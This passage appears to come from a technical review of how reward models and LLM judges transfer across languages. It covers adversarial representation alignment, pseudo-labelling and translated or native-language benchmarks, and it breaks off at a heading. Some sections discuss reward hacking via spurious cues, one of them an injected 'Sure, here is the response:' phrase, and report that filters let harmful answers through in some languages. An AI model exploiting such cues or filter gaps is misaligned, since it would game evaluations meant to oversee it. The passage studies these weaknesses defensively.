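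Wu and Choudhury also varied the mix of labelled English and unlabelled Korean data in tests on Korean legal advice, keeping the total fixed. Accuracy peaked at about 60 per cent English and 40 per cent Korean. Such a peak is plausible because English labels reduce the source error, while text in both languages improves the estimate of the distance.

### Why translated data favour the method

Every Korean answer in this test is a translation of an English one, so the two languages have the same questions in the same proportions, the same share of good answers and the same pairings. An encoder that gave each translation the same representation as its original would reduce the distance to zero and still match good answers with good answers. Item-level alignment therefore can't fail here in the way it did in the four-answer counterexample.

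The labels are also copies, so the experiment includes no preferences from Korean readers. The model with "target" labels learned from the same copied preferences. DIAL matched that model, which means DIAL can predict English-speaking readers' choices from Korean text. This solves covariate shift but not conditional shift.

A real Korean legal forum would have different questions from the English one. Suppose 30 per cent of its answers were about military service, compared with 5 per cent in the English forum. If the representations matched exactly, at least 25 per cent of the Korean answers would have to share representations with English answers about something else. This might do little harm if the same qualities make advice good on both subjects, but training against the critic would push the representations to match whether or not they do.

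### Other shifts

Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL on three shifts with no change of language. In the row below the cross-lingual one, the reward model was trained on Reddit posts that a larger Gemma model had rewritten in formal English, then tested on the original posts, with their slang and spelling mistakes. In the next row, the reward model had only ten labelled comparisons, plus 130,000 unlabelled examples, from the safety dataset CValues. In the essay experiment, the reward model was trained on short fragments of student essays and tested on whole essays of 200 to 600 words. The essay result is a rank correlation with human scores, which is 1 when the reward model puts the essays in the same order as the annotators.

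| Shift | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to three languages | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten examples to full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short to long essays (correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL closed the whole gap to the model with target labels in the cross-lingual test, roughly half of it in the next two experiments and about a seventh of it for essays. Accuracy with ten examples also depended on which ten were used, and three different samples gave 85, 97 and 94 per cent.

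On the essays, a simpler method that also trained the model to generate the preferred source texts had the same correlation of 0.56. Wu and Choudhury think the large remaining gap arose because the two tasks were too different to align. The labelling rule may also have changed, since a whole essay can be weak even if each of its parts is good, and aligning the representations would not have corrected that.

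They also applied DIAL during reinforcement learning, when the language model's answers gradually become less like those the reward model was trained on. The task was to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each round of training, DIAL aligned the representations of the old labelled answers with those of the language model's newest answers. The language model improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

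### When alignment reverses the preference

In the odd-one-out task, the right answer is the one food in a list of five that belongs to a different category from the other four. A model might train on lists of mostly fruits and then be tested on lists of mostly snacks. Over 20 combinations of source and target category, average accuracy was 32 per cent with training on the source alone and 56 per cent with DIAL, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. DIAL improved accuracy in every combination.

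Wu and Choudhury think that source-only models learned rules such as "not a fruit", which always works on lists of fruits but not on other lists. The model trained on fruits was right on 9 per cent of the snack lists, well below chance. DIAL raised this to 46 per cent.

The odd item in these lists could come from any of the other four categories. In the failure that Wu and Choudhury warn of, the odd item is always a vegetable among fruits in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target. If training compares each right answer with one wrong answer, half the answers are fruits and half are vegetables in both domains. An encoder that records only the type of food then produces the same distribution for both domains, which leaves no difference for the critic to correct. The reward model therefore prefers the wrong answers in the target, as it did with the encoder that placed good English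 answers with bad Korean ones.

Wu and Choudhury recommend more varied target data. If the odd item among the vegetables were sometimes a sauce or a dessert, an encoder that recorded the type of food would produce different distributions for source and target, and the critic would penalize it. It is much harder to say how varied preference data in a new language would have to be, because nobody can list the misleading rules in advance.

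### Later tests of invariant reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested adversarial training when the standard of judgement changes together with the prompts. They used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged answers to some prompts by how helpful they were and answers to others by how harmless they were. An extended version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgements on the helpfulness prompts, which made it possible to test whether a reward model could apply each standard to the other kind of prompt.

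The reward model has a shared encoder and a separate reward head for each standard. An adversary learns to predict from the encoder's representation which standard the annotator used, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The adversary raised accuracy on the unusual combinations when the training data included some of them, especially when they were rare. When the training data included none, accuracy on these combinations was just below 55 per cent with or without the adversary.

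Language and readership are linked in a similar way, since English-speaking readers judge English answers and Korean readers judge Korean ones. DIAL has even less information than the models in this experiment, which had labels for both standards. The result suggests that adversarial training can make better use of a small overlap, such as some Korean readers' judgements of English answers, but can't make up for having none.

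*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary differently. Its method, CausalRM, splits the representation into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. The adversary tries to predict preferences from the other part, and the encoder learns to remove whatever information in that part makes this possible. Information about quality should then collect in the part that determines the score, and features such as length in the other. The method needs no target data and does not match distributions across domains.

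On unfamiliar mathematics problems, CausalRM had an average pairwise accuracy of 85.6 per cent, compared with 83.0 for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar dialogue datasets, it averaged 62.3 per cent, compared with 59.7, although it was slightly less accurate than the standard model on the Reddit collection from which Wu and Choudhury took their forums (53.9 per cent, compared with 54.2).

Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" as a misleading cue to 80 per cent of the preferred training answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. The phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected test answers. Average accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. None of these experiments changed the language.

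*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a method closer to DIAL. It groups answers by an irrelevant feature, such as length, and penalises differences between the groups' distributions of representations. A developer could group answers by language instead, but the method would then have the same weakness as DIAL.

### Adaptation with artificial preferences

A developer can also add information about the target without changing the representations. *Relic* (2025) does this by prompting the reward model with a few examples from languages with more data. On Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, this raised accuracy by 12.81 per cent compared with using no examples.

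In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared several ways of adapting language models with preference data. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with five preference methods and tested shifts from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence. All the data were in English. They evaluated the language models' answers rather than the reward models' accuracy, so their numbers are not directly comparable with DIAL's.

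The most effective strategy was pseudo-labelling. A larger language model (the teacher) answers each target prompt, and training treats this answer as better than the one already in the dataset. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on news summaries after direct preference optimization. The win rate is how often an LLM judge preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

| Training data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
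|---|---|---|
| Original preferences for Reddit posts | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Teacher's summaries of news | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The middle row shows that the teacher's better writing accounts for a gain of about five points on news, and that moving its examples to the target domain adds almost sixteen more. Training on a tenth of the artificial news data still gave a win rate of 77.1 per cent.

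The apparent gain in safety was even larger. When Llama was trained with a reward model fitted to the teacher's preferences, 95.6 per cent of its answers to target prompts were safe, compared with 39.5 per cent for a reward model fitted to the source preferences. The first version of Llama had also learned to imitate the teacher's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward model. With OLMo, imitation alone was enough to reach 95.6 per cent.

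Pseudo-labelling made the summaries much more alike. On a measure of how much repeated answers to one prompt differ in meaning, Llama scored 0.46 after imitating the original Reddit summaries, but 0.07 to 0.08 after pseudo-labelling with methods that train on a fixed dataset. About a tenth of the summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", roughly the same share as in the teacher's writing. The LLM judge did not penalise this.

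Pseudo-labels can get around the impossibility result for unlabelled data because the teacher adds outside information about the target, but they are only as good as that information. If the teacher scored the casual message to one's boss higher, a Korean reward model trained on its labels would learn the same preference, and an accuracy test that used those labels would not reveal the mistake.

The cooking experiment shows that a judge can miss a difference in standards between forums. With an ordinary judge, models trained on engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions, even though they often answered them like engineers, for example by treating a roast turkey as a problem of heat and fat. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, models trained only on engineering data saw their win rates fall by three to four points,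 while a pseudo-labelled model's win rate rose by 3.5.

### Transfer without invariance

A reward model can rank pairs correctly without invariant representations. Suppose every Korean answer has the representation h + v, where h is the representation of its English translation and v is the same for all answers. Its score then differs from the translation's only by the constant ⟨u, v⟩, which does not change any verdict. The Wasserstein distance between the languages is the length of v, which can be arbitrarily large. Removing v would reduce the distance estimated by DIAL's critic to zero without changing any verdict, so the four-point gain must have come from other changes to the representations.

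In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain how pretraining on unlabelled data can produce representations of this kind. They studied contrastive pretraining for images, which makes the representations of altered versions of the same image (such as crops or recoloured copies) similar and those of random images dissimilar. A classifier then learns from labelled source images only.

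Their simplest example has four inputs: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. Alterations sometimes make one input look like another, and the probability that two inputs arise as altered versions of the same image measures how strongly they are connected. Let ρ be this probability for an input with itself, α for the same object in a different style, β for a different object in the same style, and γ when both differ. Pretraining finds the main patterns in these connections, and each pattern has a strength:

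| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ |
| Style | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ |
| Object | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β |

A three-dimensional representation keeps the three strongest patterns. For example, if ρ = 0.12, α = 0.05, β = 0.06 and γ = 0.02, the object pattern has strength 0.09 and the mixed pattern 0.03, so the representation leaves out the mixed pattern. A classifier trained on the sketches then has to use the object pattern, which also separates clocks from butterflies in the photos. The classifier makes no errors on the photos, even though the style pattern distinguishes photos from sketches perfectly.

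Swapping α and γ connects a clock photo more closely to a butterfly sketch than to a clock sketch. The strengths of the object and mixed patterns also swap, and the representation keeps the mixed one. The sketches' representations are unchanged, but the classifier now labels every photo wrongly.

Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes and images in a random-graph model. If α and β are both larger than γ and smaller than ρ, the target error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images per class and domain. The guarantee weakens as γ approaches α or β.

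In experiments with real images, contrastive pretraining did about as well as adversarial alignment or better. On DomainNet, which includes photos and sketches of 40 kinds of object, target accuracy was 44.9 per cent after pretraining and 45.8 per cent after alignment. On two other collections, pretraining scored higher, with 75.1 per cent against 71.3 and 62.0 against 57.5. Yet the DomainNet domains were easier to tell apart after pretraining, when a classifier did so with an error of 8 per cent, compared with 14 per cent after alignment. By the formula 1 − 2e, these errors correspond to divergences of about 0.85 and 0.73, so a bound based on divergence would favour the aligned model.

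In the representation, the direction that distinguished domains was almost perpendicular to the directions that distinguished classes, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02. Pretraining also depended on images that connect the domains. When Shen and colleagues left out the images that were easiest to assign to one domain, accuracy fell less than when they kept only those images.

Multilingual language models might transfer preferences for a similar reason. Their training text contains translations, shared names and numbers, and passages that mix languages, which could connect a good Korean answer more strongly to good English answers than to bad ones. But the theorem covers models that learn by contrasting altered images, and these models learn by predicting words, so it does not apply to them directly. Checking the condition would also require knowing which Korean answers are good.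 Translated comparisons that keep their original labels could provide a rough check, as long as Korean readers agree with those labels.

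## How much accuracy is lost when the same comparisons are translated?

Researchers usually measure how much accuracy a reward model loses between languages by translating a set of English comparisons, keeping the labels, and subtracting the pairwise accuracy on the translations from the accuracy on the originals. In 2023, LeVine and colleagues did this with a small open summary-ranking model from the OpenAssistant project, which was right on 72.3 per cent of the English pairs. The table shows its accuracy after machine translation, in per cent, for each language.

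| Translated part | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Answers only | 65.5 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Both | 64.5 | 63.5 | 65.3 |

Translating the answers reduced accuracy much more than translating the prompts did, and the model seems to have made little use of the prompts. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random English words, accuracy fell less than they had expected. A model that can rank many summaries without the original text is probably relying on how the summaries are written, which translation changes.

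The model's confidence did not indicate the loss of accuracy. Its confidence in a verdict is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer it ranks higher, and in a well-calibrated model this matches the share of verdicts that are correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.5 points in English, 10.8 with translated prompts and 20.0 with translated answers. With translated answers, accuracy fell further than confidence did.

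These results come from one early model and three languages closely related to English. Later tests cover many more models and languages, but they also rely on translation and have the same strengths and weaknesses that come with it.

### What translation holds fixed and what it adds

Like the cross-lingual test of DIAL, a translated test keeps the questions, answer pairs and labels of the English original. It therefore measures the effect of covariate shift, but not differences in what Korean users ask, what mistakes chatbots make in Korean or which answers Korean readers prefer.

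The labelling rule stays the same only if the translation preserves what made one answer better. Suppose an English answer lost because of its clumsy grammar. A translation system may correct the grammar, so the two Korean answers are equally good but the label still favours one. The system may also introduce a mistake that makes the better answer worse than the other. A reward model that then prefers the other answer ranks the Korean answers correctly, but the test counts this as an error.

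Even a few such pairs can noticeably lower measured accuracy. Suppose translation erases the difference between the answers in 4 per cent of pairs, so that a reward model can only guess on these. A model that is right on 90 per cent of English pairs and reads Korean equally well would score 0.96 × 90 + 0.04 × 50 = 88.4 per cent. The loss of 1.6 points would come entirely from the translation. The best recent models show losses of about this size.

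Translated text also tends to have a distinct style, called translationese, and *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) treats its influence on LLM judges as a bias to reduce. The measured loss can be larger than the loss Korean users would experience because translation introduces errors, or smaller because the test ignores how their questions and preferences differ from those in the original comparisons.

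### How M-RewardBench was made

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench from RewardBench, an English test with 2,985 comparisons. They used Google Translate to produce 23 versions, which include Chinese in both simplified and traditional characters. People then checked the translations and removed items that contained several errors or made sense only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon" and another for corrections to an English sentence. The team also dropped some programming questions, such as those about Excel functions, because machine translation handles them poorly. This left 96 per cent of the original set.

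To check whether the copied labels were still correct, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of three languages which answer was better in each of a sample of translated pairs. The table shows how often the speakers agreed with the label before and after the researchers refined the data.

| Language | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
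| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

The later figures probably overstate how well the labels match native speakers' own preferences. Most disagreements were in the safety category, where a speaker had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the speakers and updated the labels to fit the category's purpose. Some of the increase therefore comes from speakers accepting the benchmark's standard rather than from their original preferences. The earlier figures are also hard to interpret, since English speakers might disagree with some of the original labels too.

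In a separate check of 50 items, authors who spoke Indonesian or Spanish sometimes preferred the answer labeled as rejected in English. One Indonesian item asks how to prepare valerian or kava root for anxiety, and one answer gives general guidelines while the other declines to help. Gureja and colleagues note that M-RewardBench doesn't explicitly test such differences in preference.

### Losses in models from 2024

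Gureja and colleagues tested about two dozen models, all from 2024 or earlier. Every model scored lower on the translations than on the English original. Generative reward models lost 3 points on average and at most 6. Classifier and implicit reward models lost more than 8 on average, and the worst model of each type lost more than 13. The models also differed in size and training languages, so these averages do not isolate the effect of model type.

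The losses varied by category. Chat contains ordinary requests, and Chat-Hard contains pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately tempting. Safety covers when to refuse, and Reasoning covers mathematics and programming. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for five of the top ten models on the translations, and the average for all ten.

| Model | Type | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
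|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | generative | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | classifier | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |
| Average of the top ten | | −6.2 | −5.6 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

On Chat, the seven generative models in the top ten lost 1.7 points on average, while the two classifiers and the implicit model lost 17. On Chat-Hard, the generative models did no better than the others. Their advantage in this test therefore comes largely from easy conversations, which most of them judge almost as well in translation as in English.

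Reasoning had the smallest losses. Gureja and colleagues also found that models changed their verdicts less often in Reasoning and Safety than in Chat. They point out that answers in Reasoning and Safety can be checked against an objective standard. Translation may also matter less for calculations and computer programs, because much of their content looks the same in every language.

According to the paper's text, accuracy averaged over all models was highest in Portuguese, at 68.7 per cent, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.8. However, the scores in its full results table average 70.5 per cent for Portuguese, 66.1 for Arabic and 64.1 for Persian, the lowest. The gap between the best and worst languages is about six points either way.

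For a single model, the gap can be much smaller or larger. GPT-4 Turbo scored from 81.9 per cent in Persian to 85.2 in French. Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier, scored 75.2 per cent in Portuguese and 56.3 in Hindi. A developer who tested it only in Portuguese, Spanish and German would have no reason to expect that it does little better than guessing in Hindi.

Some of the loss comes from the translations themselves. Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with translations by NLLB, the open system that Wu and Choudhury used for their Korean, Thai and Chinese data. Reward models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google translations, which Gureja and colleagues consider better. For the generative models, this difference is equal to a good part of the average loss. Better translations might reduce the measured loss further, but Gureja and colleagues did not test professional translations.

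M-RewardBench also includes 800 comparisons between translations of the same sentence, from German or Chinese into English or the reverse. GPT-4o did best on these, scoring 82.5 per cent. They test knowledge of two languages at once and have no English-only counterpart, so they do not measure the accuracy lost in translation.

### Newer text models

Reward models have improved a great deal on this test since 2024. *mR3* lists both English and translated scores for a range of generative models, most from 2025. All of them received their instructions in English.

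| Model | English | Translated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | −1.3 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | −1.6 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | −0.6 |
| RM-R1-32B | 90.9% | 88.0% | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 88.5% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 84.5% | −3.5 |

Most models in the full list lost between one and three points. A few older and weaker ones did slightly better on the translations. For example, M-Prometheus-7B scored 76.8 per cent in English and 77.5 per cent in translation.

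A three-point loss in accuracy matters more when a model makes few errors to begin with. RM-R1-32B misranks 9.1 per cent of the English pairs and 12.0 per cent of the translated ones, an increase of about a third. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase is about an eighth.

At this level of accuracy, some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Native speakers agreed with 94 to 98 per cent of the refined labels in the three languages that Gureja and colleagues checked, so a reward model that always agreed with those speakers would also score between 94 and 98 per cent.

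In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested two more recent models before using them to train and evaluate multilingual chatbots. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier reward model, was trained only on English preferences but is built on a multilingual language model. It scored 88.2 per cent on average across the 23 versions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an LLM judge, scored 90.8 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original tests, had scored 83.5 per cent.

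A classifier trained on English preferences now ranks translated pairs better than any model did in 2024. Zhang and colleagues give no English scores for Skywork or Qwen3.6, so we don't know how much accuracy either model loses in translation. Skywork averaged 90.7 per cent in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, and its overall average implies about 87.3 per cent for the other 17 versions. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.6 are 91.3 and 90.6 per cent, so its accuracy is nearly the same in both groups.

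Newer models do not always have a high average. Magistral-Small-2509, a 24-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues used as a second judge, averaged only 78.9 per cent.

### Judging images and text

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to questions about images. Its benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, has more than 60,000 comparisons in 25 languages, including English. About half come from VL-RewardBench, a set of English comparisons with preference labels, and the rest are about charts. Gemini-3-Pro translates the question and both answers, while the image stays the same in every language.

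On the VL-RewardBench half, GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 22 models. It scored 81.7 per cent in English, 81.3 on average and 80.6 in Kazakh, the only language in the test that Laskar and colleagues class as low-resource (having little text available for training). Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, averaged 68.8 per cent but scored only 62.0 in Kazakh. Several models did worse than guessing in every language. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 40.8 per cent, so its small differences between languages are not a sign of quality.

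GPT-5 lost only about a point on the Kazakh translations, so they must have preserved most of what distinguishes a better answer from a worse one. The larger drop for Qwen3-VL-32B on the same translations is therefore mainly due to a weakness of the model rather than poor translation.

Translation quality still had a large effect. With two weaker versions of Gemini as translators, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8 per cent to 64.4 and 58.1 per cent. The Qwen models kept the same ranking, so Laskar and colleagues conclude that their findings reflect the judges and not the translations. This is convincing for comparisons between models but less so for comparisons between languages, because a translator may be worse in some languages than in others, and a stable ranking of models would not reveal this.

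Their direct checks of the translations were limited as well. An English speaker checked about 200 items that had been translated back into English and rated 0.5 per cent of them bad. Back-translation can hide mistakes, though, since a system may turn an awkward Kazakh sentence into good English. Bengali was the only language in which a native speaker read the translations themselves, rating 73 per cent of 300 items perfect and the other 27 per cent good.

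The chart questions had no human labels, so Laskar and colleagues tested only open models, comparing their verdicts with GPT-5's. Thirteen of the 15 models agreed with GPT-5 most often in English, and ten agreed least often in Kazakh. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5 per cent of a 300-item sample.

Many LLM judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and this bias was larger outside English. Laskar and colleagues measured it as the difference in accuracy between the two possible orders. For the InternVL-3.5 models, the average difference was 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in other languages. For the Gemma-3 models, it rose from 5.1 to 10.0 points. A judge that is less able to tell two answers apart may rely more on their order. Testing each pair in both orders, as Laskar and colleagues did, at least reveals the bias.

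### Verdicts that change

Accuracy can fall only slightly in translation even when many verdicts change, because some verdicts that were wrong in English become right. If 10 per cent of a model's verdicts go from right to wrong and 8 per cent go from wrong to right, its accuracy falls by two percentage points, although 18 per cent of its verdicts have changed. Gureja and colleagues found that no model gave the same verdicts in every language, and that more accurate models were not always more consistent. For example, Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B on the translations but changed its verdicts more often.

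*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) counted the changes in both directions. Jev is a decision model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. It outputs a probability for each possible judgment instead of writing a verdict. It costs far less to run than an LLM judge, and GPT-6.1 was 31 to 61 times as expensive in these tests.

The parallel part of their study used 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. For each question, the judge received the four options and one proposed answer, and had to label that answer correct or incorrect. It did this twice per question, once with the correct option and once with a wrong one. The judge therefore assessed single answers rather than preference pairs, and as with the exam questions of Son and colleagues, readers' preferences cannot affect the result.

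| Judge | Accuracy in English | Average accuracy in the other 22 languages | Same verdict as in English | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 93.1% (Yoruba) |
| Jev | 93.6% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 74.9% (Yoruba) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 82.5% | 85.7% | 66.4% (Burmese) |

Translation changed 14 per cent of Qwen's verdicts and lowered its accuracy by about seven points. Jev's verdicts in Yoruba matched its English ones only 77.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was 18.7 points lower, so about 20.6 per cent of its verdicts must have turned from right to wrong and 1.9 per cent from wrong to right. Limited training data do not always have this effect. In Albanian, which the dataset also classes as low-resource, Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 96.8 per cent of the time.

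Across the seven low-resource languages, 10.5 per cent of Jev's judgments changed from right in English to wrong in translation, and 1.4 per cent changed from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. Such errors made up 8.25 per cent of all its judgments in those languages, compared with 1.03 per cent for GPT-6.1. Qwen tended instead to reject correct answers that it had accepted in English. Liu and colleagues found both errors in one question. All three judges were right in English, but in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong option, Qwen rejected the correct one, and GPT-6.1 judged both correctly.

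The language of the instructions made little difference. When Liu and colleagues translated them to match the questions, Jev's accuracy fell from 89.4 to 89.2 per cent. This suggests that the loss comes from the questions and answers, not from their being in a different language from the instructions.

A shift in a model's probabilities can cause errors in yes-or-no judgments without affecting pairwise accuracy. Jev accepts an answer when its probability of being correct is above one half. If every probability rises in Yoruba, Jev accepts more wrong answers, even if it still gives the correct ones higher probabilities. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, does not depend on the cut-off. Jev's AUROC was 97.8 per cent in English and averaged 93.4 in the low-resource languages, a drop of 4.4 points. Its accuracy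 fell by 9.2 points in the same languages. Jev became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but the fixed cut-off probably added to its errors.

### When every score moves

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shifts using the English comparisons in M-RewardBench and their translations. It tested four classifier reward models and four LLM judges that marked each answer from 1 to 5. All eight scored the same content differently depending on its language. The judges' average marks differed by about half a point between languages. Scores tended to be high for Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic and low for English, French and Italian.

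The reward models tended to give higher average scores in languages with less web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81. This is surprising because language models generally perform worse in languages with less training text. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model gives higher scores when it is uncertain. Scores did rise with uncertainty, but the language still affected the score after they controlled for uncertainty.

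Pairwise accuracy doesn't change when the scores of both answers shift by the same amount, but such a shift matters when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. Zhou and colleagues set this cut-off at the median score for each model and category and applied it to all languages. Acceptance rates for the reward models differed by up to 43 points between languages, and by up to 34 points even where pairwise accuracy was above 95 per cent.

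On safety questions, Skywork-LLaMA-8B correctly ranked 93 per cent of English pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian pairs, a loss of six points. But the share of answers it accepted rose from 23 per cent in English to 67 per cent in Ukrainian. For a prompt asking why free speech leads to hate speech, it scored the answer that challenged this premise higher in both languages. The worse answer, which treated the premise as true, scored −4.51 in English and was filtered out, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

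The shift may be smaller in some newer reward models. Zhang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score answers a chatbot had written in seven European languages. Average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, while scores within a language typically varied by about 6 points. But the answers were not translations of one another, so differences in their quality could have hidden a shift. The seven languages also did not include any of those that Zhou and colleagues found to receive the highest scores.

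A separate cut-off for each language would correct the acceptance rates, but the filter would first have to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard language detector labelled 44 per cent of the prompts as English. Skywork-LLaMA-8B gives English low scores, so its English cut-off was low, and applying it to the mislabelled prompts raised the share of accepted answers from 50 to 75 per cent.

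## What do tests written in the target language add?

A translated test copies its labels from English, so it can't detect pairs on which Korean readers prefer the other answer. Suppose Korean and English-speaking readers differ on 6 per cent of the translated pairs. A reward model that always matches the English speakers' preferences scores 100 per cent on the test but agrees with Korean readers on only 94 per cent of pairs. A model that always matches the Korean readers' preferences scores 94 per cent, so the test ranks the two models in the wrong order for Korean use. With this much disagreement, any model's error on Korean readers' preferences lies within 6 points of its measured error, so if the measured error is 10 per cent, the true one could be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent. The test doesn't measure the gap between the two labelling rules, which is the last term in the bound by Zhao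 and colleagues.

Tests written or judged in the target language can include this gap, but most of them also change the prompts and answers. A lower score may then come from unfamiliar text, worse answers, inconsistent annotators or different preferences.

### Tasks that do not survive translation

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built *MM-EVAL*, a test of 4,981 answer pairs in 18 languages. They avoided translating a whole English test, partly because translation leaves out problems that arise only in other languages. The test's five main parts each cover a different set of languages.

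| Part | Pairs | Languages | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | correct solution to a mathematics problem | incorrect solution |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | answer that people ranked higher | answer that people ranked lower |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | correct answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | incorrect answer |
| Language hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | answer in the language of the prompt | same answer with foreign words inserted |
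| Safety | 914 | 10 | refusal with an explanation | harmful answer |

The linguistics questions are of the kind that Gureja and colleagues had to remove from M-RewardBench, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Here, annotators compiled the word lists separately in each language. GPT-4 was right on 97 per cent of the English and Spanish pairs, 89 per cent of the Catalan and 79 per cent of the German. A question about Catalan rhymes has no English counterpart, so the gap between the labelling rules is undefined for it. The loss on such questions therefore falls under the divergence or λ.

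Only the chat part of *MM-EVAL* records people's preferences, and it covers no languages with little web text. In the other parts, the facts or the researchers' own rules determine the better answer. Most of the benchmark therefore measures how well a model handles new kinds of input, and can't detect conditional shift.

The twelve models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and their overall accuracy ranged from 51 to 76 per cent. The best was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier reward model. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4 and URM, another classifier, in the four languages common to the reasoning and safety parts.

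| Language | GPT-4, reasoning | URM, reasoning | GPT-4, safety | URM, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.7% | 66.1% | 51.6% | 78.3% |
| Japanese | 85.2% | 67.6% | 38.5% | 65.9% |
| Thai | 80.5% | 69.0% | 39.6% | 58.2% |
| Swahili | 84.0% | 76.7% | 37.6% | 40.9% |

Both models judged mathematics better in Swahili than in English. Son and colleagues attribute this to the incorrect solutions, which a Qwen model wrote in the language of each question. Its mistakes are easier to spot in languages it knows less well than English. The divergence D would reflect this change in the input distribution, but here the change makes the target pairs easier.

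On safety, URM scored 37 points lower in Swahili than in English, far more than chance would explain with about 90 pairs per language. But Google Translate produced the harmful answer in each pair from English, whereas GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusal directly in the target language, and Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent. A model could pick many refusals by style alone, so part of URM's drop may come from failing to detect clumsy Swahili. Eight of the twelve models scored below 50 per cent on the safety part overall, which means they rated the harmful answer higher in most pairs.

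Son and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark, *MM-EVAL*, predicts how useful a reward model is. A small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each problem in a multilingual set of competition mathematics, and five reward models each picked the solution they scored highest. The results were closely related to the models' rankings on *MM-EVAL* (R² = 0.85) and almost unrelated to their rankings on RewardBench and its translation, M-RewardBench. This is encouraging for tests built for several languages, but it rests on only five reward models and may not extend to chat, since two-fifths of *MM-EVAL* is mathematics.

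### Unequal scores for equal answers

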